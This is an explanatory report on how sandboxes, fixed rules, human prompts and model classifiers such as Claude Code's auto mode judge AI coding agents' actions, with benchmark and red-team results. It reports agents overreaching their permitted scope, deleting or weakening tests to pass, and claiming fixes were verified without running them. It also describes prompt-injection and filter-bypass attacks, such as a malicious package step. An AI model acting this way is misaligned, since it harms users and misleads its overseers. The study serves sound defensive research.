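An update can break a working sandbox. *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, describes how the standard shell in a new release of macOS began reading some system values that were not on the sandbox's list of permissions. Every sandboxed command then failed without printing any output, although none was doing anything unsafe.

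Agents also have to recognise when isolation has blocked a command. Cursor's agents often repeated a blocked command without asking for more access. Cursor's engineers changed the error messages to identify which restriction had caused the failure and, in some cases, to include a suggestion to request permission. The agents then recovered from failures much better, and their scores on Cursor's internal benchmark improved.

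### How much work agents still complete

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. It tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each task under each of three policies. The open policy gave agents full administrator rights and unrestricted network access. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strict policy tightened privileges further, limited the network to about 205 approved domains and allowed writing only in a small set of folders, but did not restrict reading.

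Every combination's success rate was 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points lower under the strict policy than under the open one, and its average cost per task was 16% to 167% higher. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, the overall success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

Most of this loss came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, so agents had to find another way. Their success rate on these tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, it fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. An organisation can therefore get a good idea of which work a sandbox will disrupt by first running known solutions inside it.

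The agents rarely gave up early. The extra failures were mostly runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong answer. Many agents built workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source when they could not install it. In 100 runs of one task under each policy, the strict policy had almost the same success rate as the open one, but its median cost was 2.9 times as high.

The comparison with the open policy probably overstates how much isolation would reduce agents' success for most developers. Removing administrator rights alone lowered success on the 82 tasks to 66.9%, and all the other restrictions together lowered it by only another 1.8 points. Wang and Zheng note that developers can rarely use these rights freely on their own accounts, so many agents already work without them. Davidovich and colleagues also did not tell the agents about the restrictions, and Cursor's experience suggests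 that clear explanations would have recovered some of the loss. On the other hand, the list of 205 approved domains was generous. When a task needed a blocked site, an agent could usually get an equivalent file from an approved one, and a shorter list would have left fewer of these alternatives.

### What security software can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for suspicious behaviour. It cannot monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, because from the outside the machine looks like a single process. Anthropic lists this among the risks it missed, and says corporate security teams raised it when they evaluated the product. Administrators can now retrieve logs, but only afterwards. If an agent started damaging files in its folder, the company's detection software might not raise an alarm in time to stop it.

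*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the agent's activity from outside. The agent runs in one virtual machine, and all its network and storage requests go through a second one, which checks them against the rules and logs them. An agent that took over its own machine could not change the log as long as the second machine remained secure. In tests on a small development board, the design cut network bandwidth by half or more, though the researchers expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks. The log shows what passes in and out of the agent's machine, but not everything that happens inside it. For example, it would show that a build script had tried to contact an unknown server, but not necessarily what the script had done first.

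## How do people and models judge code before it runs, and how often are they right?

An approver has to judge a command before it runs, usually within seconds. Most coding agents use fixed rules to decide routine cases and leave the rest to a person or a model.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares a proposed command with a pattern, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Rules are fast and give the same answer every time. OpenCode, which has no sandbox, depends on them. According to *Harness Engineering*, its default settings let an agent do almost anything inside the project folder, but OpenCode asks the user about files outside that folder, `.env` files (which often hold passwords), and agents that seem stuck in a loop.

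When a user answers a prompt with "always allow", OpenCode turns that approval into a rule. It parses the command and looks up the program in a table of about 130 entries to find how many words identify the type of command. The number for `git` is two, so approving one commit creates the rule `git commit *`, which covers later commits but not `git push`. The number for `npm run`, which starts a project's own scripts, is three, so approving `npm run test` does not cover other scripts.

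This is more careful than allowing every command that begins with `npm`, but the rule still matches only the words of the command. Like `make clean`, `npm run test` runs whatever a project file specifies, in this case `package.json`. An agent that can edit that file could change what the command does and then run it under the old approval.

Some checkers pass unclear cases to a model. Wu and colleagues describe one, CARE, that checks a command's syntax, the paths it uses and where its code came from, then sends a model any cases that remain unclear. They point out that the model is still judging text, and propose running the command in a sandbox first and judging its effects.

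### Permission prompts

When no rule decides whether a command may run, many agents show it to the user and wait for an answer. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they respond. The practitioners considered the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. How closely they looked also depended on their trust in the agent and how much time they had. They understood the agent mainly through what they could inspect, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure what it did out of their view.

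Approval prompts may not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. These counts don't show how often users miss a harmful command, because the reports leave out cases where a prompt prevented damage.

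The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users was up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Many users had also stopped most prompts from appearing. Anthropic found that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Nearly all of them allowed broad access, with 43% of users allowing an interpreter such as Python and about another 5% allowing every shell command. A quarter of sessions started with the checks off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

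OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another agent with no checks.

The model that reviews requests in Codex accepts about 99% of them, an even higher share than people accept in Claude Code. To find out whether the few requests they refuse are the harmful ones, researchers have to test both the model and people on commands already known to be harmful.

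### How auto mode decides

Auto mode in Claude Code replaces the person with a model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. It became the default for individual and team subscriptions in August 2026 and later for every plan. Anthropic's current documentation names Claude Sonnet 5 as the usual classifier, whichever model is doing the user's work. A proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, and a matching rule usually settles the matter. Auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one covering every `python` command, and restores it when the user leaves the mode.
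2. Claude Code allows most actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder, which the user can review and undo through version control. Edits to certain protected files still go to the classifier.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, mainly shell commands, network requests, calls to outside tools and changes outside the project folder. In a fast first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it allows the action, the action runs.
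4. If the first stage blocks the action, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before answering. The action runs unless this second stage also blocks it.
5. After a block, the agent receives a reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the small share that fail. A false block usually leads to one retry rather than ending the session, which matters for tasks that run for hours.

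The classifier's instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it out, weakening security, running code from unknown sources, and bypassing review on shared systems. A list of exceptions permits routine actions that would otherwise match a rule, such as installing packages the project already declares. The classifier then judges whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order.

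An approval also has to be specific. To allow a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared project, the user has to name the branch, and "you can force-push" is not enough. A general prohibition such as "don't push" does work, and the classifier then blocks pushes even where the standard rules would allow them. But it finds this instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, so the prohibition is lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

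### Why the classifier does not read the agent's explanations

Before the classifier reads the conversation, Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls. The classifier uses the user's messages, the commands and other actions the agent proposed, and the project's standing instructions.

The agent's messages might mislead the classifier. To finish its task, an agent could write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a server was definitely its own. Prompt injections arrive in the results of tool calls, such as the contents of web pages and files, so withholding those results keeps an attacker's text from reaching the classifier directly. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to upload the project's passwords to some address "for validation". The classifier never receives the file, but its input still includes the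 upload of passwords, which the user did not ask for.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. The classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. When Anthropic removed both of those and the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions of any version but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

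Because the classifier does not see tool results, it cannot always tell where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier may not know whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since started giving the classifier some of the facts it would otherwise miss. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself now checks whether the project has any and passes the answer to the classifier.

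A separate detector also scans tool results for injected instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the classifier reviews the instructions first, because they look like a request from the user in the second agent's record.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | False blocks among 10,000 real tool calls | Misses among 52 real overreaching actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
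|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it cannot add a false block or catch anything the first stage missed. In these tests, it released about 95% of the harmless actions and about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first stage had stopped.

In the earlier example of 100,000 commands, 100 of them harmful, the first stage alone would let about 7 harmful commands run instead of 17, but it would also block about 8,500 harmless ones instead of 400. A user whose agent was blocked on one command in twelve would soon turn the checks off.

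The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The test may also have been too easy. The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they include no overreach that everybody overlooked. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so its 6.6% may be better than it would be on new cases.

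In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

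Anthropic ran this evaluation itself. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since tested auto mode independently on deliberately ambiguous requests. In March, Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex has a narrower job because it checks only requests to leave the sandbox. In a typical 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven. In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83%, because OpenAI wrote its cases for the test, whereas Anthropic's came from real sessions.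 Trębacz and colleagues also report that attackers in their tests could mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

### People and auto mode on the same commands

For its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic directly compared auto mode with people. It paid a research vendor to recruit 1,053 professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved, and recorded the tester's answer.

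The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often only one of them stopped a command, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

This table suggests that people would catch very little of what the model misses. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. If the errors had been independent, testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

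The overlap is probably not due to chance, because chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time if each trial were independent. Some commands may look harmless to both people and models. But Anthropic did not report how many different commands it used, so a few hard ones may account for most of the 116. The result also applies to people who answer every prompt, and someone who saw only a few difficult cases each day might do better.

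The 13.6% may understate how careful developers are with their own work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and a person looking after a company's production database has more reason to read the prompt. Anthropic also did not publish how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in this study, which matters because an approver that refused everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. The false-block rate from March makes it unlikely that auto mode got its score that way, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for these limitations to change which did better.

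### Fatigue and rarity

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic did not explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so part of the decline could have another cause. For example, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

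People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have found it in radiologists and airport baggage screeners. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the displays contained a T. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 displays with a T and, after each answer to one of these, told the students that it had contained one. In those blocks, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any extra false alarms.

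A coding tool could use the same method by occasionally showing a fake dangerous command, much as airports project images of weapons into scanned bags. In a second experiment, students looked for two letters, and the planted displays mainly helped them find the letter that appeared in those displays more often. Fake deletion commands might therefore do little to help users notice a command that steals a password. Searching for letters also differs from reading commands, and nobody in this study had to judge whether an action was appropriate.

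*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people can do much better than 13.6%. The study, which had no institutional or company funding, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, spending about eight seconds on each prompt.

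This was easier than supervising a coding agent because overreach was common, the session was short, and the prompts described each action in plain language. The study can't separate these effects. Not every approval was a mistake, since a user may be glad of an action they didn't request. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

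Adding a model did not help Yan's participants. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time, even though the model had correctly flagged them.

Yan also had 35 participants write their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group stopped only about 40% of the overreaching actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant asked, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

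### Apollo's retest and the flagged sessions

The August announcement includes two further comparisons. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode missed. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version with attacks it had not shared.

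Auto mode now caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the withheld attacks is better evidence that the classifier improved generally and didn't just learn Apollo's examples. Anthropic did not give a new false-block rate with these figures, so some of the gain could have come from blocking more actions overall, including safe ones.

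Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot and says Anthropic implemented Apollo's recommendations. Neither organisation says who paid for the work. Apollo plans to run more such tests, beginning with leading AI companies, so it has some interest in staying on good terms with them.

For the other comparison, Anthropic took customer sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to such use. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

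These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which could distort the comparison. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, and serious harm occurred in 63 sessions in each. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally dangerous. Auto mode sessions run longer without interruption and may well contain more that a safety system would flag.

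Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic advises them to review actions themselves when changing important production systems. Those who follow this advice will do more of the riskiest work with manual approval. The comparison is useful because it concerns real harm in real sessions, but it can't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

### No successes in 720 attacks

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which it did not show to Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. Each attack tried to make the agent do something irreversible, such as sending out private data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

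When every attempt fails, the risk may still be above zero, but the number of attempts limits how large it can plausibly be. Suppose the attempts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of succeeding. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The upper limit is about 0.4% for 720 independent attempts and about 4% for 72.

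Trajectory Labs' attempts were not independent, because a model that resists a particular fake web page once will probably resist it again. Nine more runs of that scenario therefore provide less information than nine new scenarios would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, explains that a group of results counts as a single observation if they always agree and as separate observations if they are unrelated.

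When runs of the same scenario are partly correlated, a standard correction divides the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ were 0.5, the 720 runs would be worth about 131 independent ones, and the upper limit would be about 2.3%. These results can't be used to estimate ρ, because every run ended the same way. The cautious limit for a new attack of the same general kind is therefore 4%, about ten times the limit for 720 independent runs.

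The test also provides little evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. With all of Claude Code's checks turned off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded.

In Codex, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. Part of that reduction may come from the sandbox, which full access removes. OpenAI had updated the reviewer by the time Anthropic published these figures.

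The attacks were refined against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A real attacker could refine them against the current models, and against auto mode itself, until one worked. The 4% limit does not cover attacks refined this way, because it applies only to attacks that resemble the 72 in the test.

Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of the injection result. He describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for a software package tell the agent to download model files with a tool called `fetch-model-files` before running the tests. The tool is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. The user asked for the tests, and the command looks like an ordinary step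 in preparing them.

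## Why do judgements about AI-generated code go wrong?

Some of an approver's misses are errors of judgement that a stronger model might avoid. A stronger model would probably not prevent the misses that happen because the approver never receives the action or has no information about what the user allows.

### Filters on generated code

The filter that NVIDIA's security team got past belonged to PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python code. According to the CERT Coordination Center's official notice about the flaw, *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), PandasAI blocked certain imports, kept lists of what it allowed, and had protections against prompts that try to override a model's rules.

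An outside researcher publicly reported a problem on 29 April 2023. NVIDIA reported further problems in June 2024. Less than three weeks later, the maintainers released a fix for the attack NVIDIA had demonstrated. In October, NVIDIA brought in the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers deal with security flaws. On 20 November the maintainers confirmed that their fix stopped the original attack, and five days later NVIDIA sent them a new version of the attack that got past the fix. The flaw received its public identifier, CVE-2024-12366, in February 2025, more than 21 months after the first report.

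The fix dealt with one demonstration, but Python offers many ways to reach the same function. A program can also, while running, work out which function to call, so a filter that checks the code beforehand may not find the function's name. The lists of allowed items failed because permitting a library also permitted the modules it had loaded. Even a list of permissions, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, can therefore allow much more than its author realises.

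The maintainers later added a language-model check and an optional sandbox. NVIDIA expects attackers to get past that check too, and considers containment the only solution that scales. Evidence from one library can't show that every filter will fail. A filter could probably work for a tiny language that only adds up columns, but coding agents need general-purpose languages.

### Edits that skip the check

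Ji and colleagues tested Claude Code's auto mode in spring 2026 with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine operations work. The requests were to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. For each request, an answer key listed the items that the agent was allowed to change. Other items had similar names, such as another person's job with the same ticket number.

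The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected items outside the permitted scope, and auto mode let 115 of the 142 run, a miss rate of 81.0%.

The classifier did not review 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) because they were edits to files in the project folder. Auto mode allows these edits without review because the user can check and undo them later. In this benchmark, however, the folder contained files such as `jobs.json`, which recorded the state of the jobs, and editing that file had the same effect as cancelling a job. Agents edited these files when they could not find the usual command, and Ji and colleagues saw no attempt to evade the classifier.

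Among the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 64 of the 91 that were out of scope (70.3%) and blocked 31.9% of those that were permitted.

If a share *u* of harmful actions bypasses the approver, and the approver misses a share *m* of the rest, the overall miss rate is *u* + (1 − *u*)*m*. Here 51 of the 142 out-of-scope actions bypassed the classifier, so *u* is 0.36. Auto mode would therefore have missed 36% of these actions even with a perfect classifier, and about 47% with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported in March.

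Anthropic's 17% is lower mainly because it comes from employees' ordinary sessions. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side and counted the edits that bypassed the classifier. Their 81% describes vague requests in crowded shared systems, not everyday coding. They ran each request only once, with one model as the agent, and had another model label the actions. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

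Even when an approver sees a command, it may not see everything the command does. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool and auto mode allowed it, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code.

### Rules that nobody stated

The AmPermBench answer key is open to question. In the broadest requests, the user asked the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" without saying whose, but the key permitted cancelling only the user's own. An approver would have had to guess this restriction.

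In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, an agent from the developers of the Qwen models. Claude Code's approver missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions that reached it, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that put the action out of scope appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

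Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request. One such rule let the agent delete only files in the development area that belonged to a user called alex and to the `auth` component. The approvers judged the same recorded actions with and without the rules:

| Approver | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, rule stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, rule stated |
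|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% (two runs) | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original miss rates differ slightly from those in the live runs because a model may answer differently when it judges the same action again. Without the rule, each approver blocked a somewhat larger share of permitted actions than of forbidden ones, so its decisions did not help tell the two apart.

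Switching to a stronger model from the same company did not make up for the missing rule. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 in Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 in Qwen Code. In Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Those refusals also raised false blocks from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

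When the agents also received the rules, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, so a clear request can prevent the problem before an approver has to catch it. But Yang and colleagues took complete and correct rules from the answer key, and did not test incomplete or mistaken ones. In practice, someone who asks an agent to clean up old jobs may not have thought about whose jobs are in the list.

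### Danger seen, consent misread

In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, such as the "clean up the PR" case, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. It treated agreement to a goal as agreement to a particular way of reaching it. It could also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar action later.

More caution does not correct this error. In AmPermBench, half of the requests concerned higher-risk targets such as production systems. The classifier's miss rate was 13 percentage points lower on these than on the lower-risk half, but its false-block rate was 26 points higher. It seems to have blocked more actions, both safe and unsafe, when the stakes were higher, though Ji and colleagues consider this comparison exploratory.

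Codex's approver sometimes made a different error, approving actions even though it had correctly judged that the user had not agreed to them. It rates separately how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with the rules stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always with a reason such as the action being small or reversible. Blocking every poorly authorised action would have stopped all 16, but it is unknown how many acceptable actions this would also have blocked.

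### Harmless steps that combine into harm

Approvers usually decide on one action at a time, but the harm may come from several actions together. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026), which classifies how agents fail, gives the example of an agent that reads sensitive data, sends it elsewhere and then erases the traces.

The same can happen by accident. Suppose an agent reads a settings file to trace an error, bundles the file with the error log, and attaches the bundle to a public bug report. Each step is a normal part of reporting a bug, but if the settings include a password, the agent has published it.

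If every step in a sequence looks like ordinary work, a classifier will block each step about as often as it blocks ordinary work. At auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4%, it would block at most about 1.2% of three-step sequences of this kind.

Auto mode deals with part of this problem. It treats commands joined on one line as a single action, and its classifier is instructed to judge the contents of any script that an agent writes and later runs. Crosley argues in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a classifier that evaluates actions one at a time can still miss harm that comes from combining them. The classifier receives the earlier commands in a session, so it has some of the information it needs to connect them, but it does not receive their output. In the bug-report example, its input would show that the agent had read a settings file but not that the file contained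 a password.

### An author without a stable record

A human programmer's past work is useful evidence about their next program because people's aims and habits usually persist. Past work is weaker evidence for a model, whose output depends heavily on the text it has just been given. For example, the model behind PandasAI wrote ordinary code in response to ordinary questions, but wrote hostile code when the question contained an attacker's text.

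Coding agents read text from many people. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, lists bug reports, review comments, error messages and release notes among places where an attacker can plant instructions. When a developer asks an agent to fix a bug from a public list, a stranger may have written part of the model's input. An attacker could also change the project's instruction files, which agents read at the start of every session, and so influence all the code the agents write afterwards.

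If an agent has run 1,000 commands without doing harm, then by the rule of three the chance of harm per command is probably below about 0.3%, but only for commands written in similar conditions. If the agent met no hostile text during those commands, its record provides almost no evidence about how it would respond to such text.

Tests with hostile text are better evidence. In the ones Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on agents running without checks succeeded far more often against GPT-5.6 Sol than against Anthropic's latest models.

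The model may also change without the user noticing. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested code obtained from DeepSeek V3.2 through the company's online service, which does not let customers choose a fixed version. Responses from the same period were labelled as coming from a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so it is unclear whether one model wrote all the code.

### Blind spots shared by writer and checker

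A second model is most useful as a checker when it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the code. Models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. Churilov gave five models from four companies the same programming questions and checked their answers for packages that do not exist. A package is ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry. The five models had 104 invented names in common. Churilov suggests that they may have learned some of these from tutorials that call a package by an informal name.

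A checker from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini shared 34% of the names that either invented, while two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shared only 18%. These figures are indirect evidence about checking, because a model that invents a name while writing code might still question it when reviewing someone else's code.

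Qwen Code uses the same model to propose and check commands. In Yang and colleagues' test, it had a miss rate of 80%, lower than the 93% of Codex, which used two different OpenAI models. This difference does not show that sharing a model is harmless, because each checker judged a different set of actions and most of the errors came from rules that neither model had been given.

Tests can contain their author's mistakes too. OWASP warns that a passing test suite provides no independent assurance if the same agent wrote both the tests and the code. If an agent wrongly believes that a shop applies a discount after tax, it may write that mistake into both the program and the test, and the test will pass. A check that doesn't depend on a model's beliefs avoids this problem. For example, looking a package up in the registry shows whether it exists, even if every model has the name wrong.

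### Invented packages and packages that change

Attackers can register a package name that models tend to invent, then publish malicious code under it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. An approver that sees only the install command cannot tell from a plausible name whether the package exists or is the one the developer needs.

Churilov collected 199,840 answers in April 2026 and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names in them were invented, depending on the model. An earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024 found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best commercial models have therefore barely improved, while DeepSeek's open model has caught up with them. Churilov first published higher rates, which fell by about a fifth after a check against the live registries. Many of the names wrongly counted as invented came from correct code in which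 a package's import name differed from the name used to install it.

Models small enough to run on a user's own computer may do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) checked 823 package names from such models and flagged 21.7% of them. Only about half of the flagged names did not exist, so the models invented about 11% of all the names checked. The other flagged names belonged to real packages with suspicious details, including `pil`, which is easy to confuse with the image library Pillow.

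Most invented package names do no harm, because the installation fails if nobody has registered the name. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 (1.1%) had appeared in a registry about six months later, at least one of them with malware. If models mentioned all these names equally often, about 0.04% of their package mentions (roughly one in 2,300) would lead to a package that someone registered after the model had invented its name. Most of those packages may be harmless.

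The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware. Churilov's models answered without looking anything up, so an agent that searches the registry first should make fewer of these mistakes.

A real package can change after someone approves it. If the install command doesn't specify a version, the installer usually fetches the latest one, which may not be the one the approver had in mind. OWASP similarly warns that when agents connect to outside tools, whoever runs a tool can alter it after the user has approved it. Relying on the earlier approval goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation.

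Specifying a package's exact version and checking its hash prevent unnoticed changes but do not show that the version is safe. OWASP notes that models often suggest versions that were current when the models were trained but now have known security flaws.

### Code that looks careful

Clear comments, tidy structure and a confident summary can make a reviewer think the author was careful. A person usually has to understand a program to document it well, but a model can produce equally polished comments for code that is wrong. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* lists as one type of failure an agent that claims to have verified a fix without having run enough to know whether it works.

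OWASP warns that reviewers concentrate on the change they asked for and miss others, such as new build settings or altered tests. It calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work but gives no measurements. It also warns that agents sometimes make a failing test suite pass by deleting or weakening tests. A reviewer who relies on the test results and a summary of the change could approve code that does not work.

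Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier partly so that they can't persuade it. In a test, the classifier did worse when it could also read the explanations and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing was one cause and that the longer record being harder to read was another. Because the explanations and tool results were added together, the test does not show how much of the effect was due to persuasion.

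### Attacks on model approvers, and the case for using them

In summer 2026, two outside researchers, Johann Rehberger and veganmosfet, got Claude Code to run hostile code in most of their trials with auto mode on. Willison (2026) describes Rehberger's work in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, and veganmosfet (2026) reports the other trials in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*. In a few of Rehberger's runs, the agent noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent's command. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attacks do not contradict these results because, as Crosley points out, Trajectory Labs did not test Rehberger's attack.

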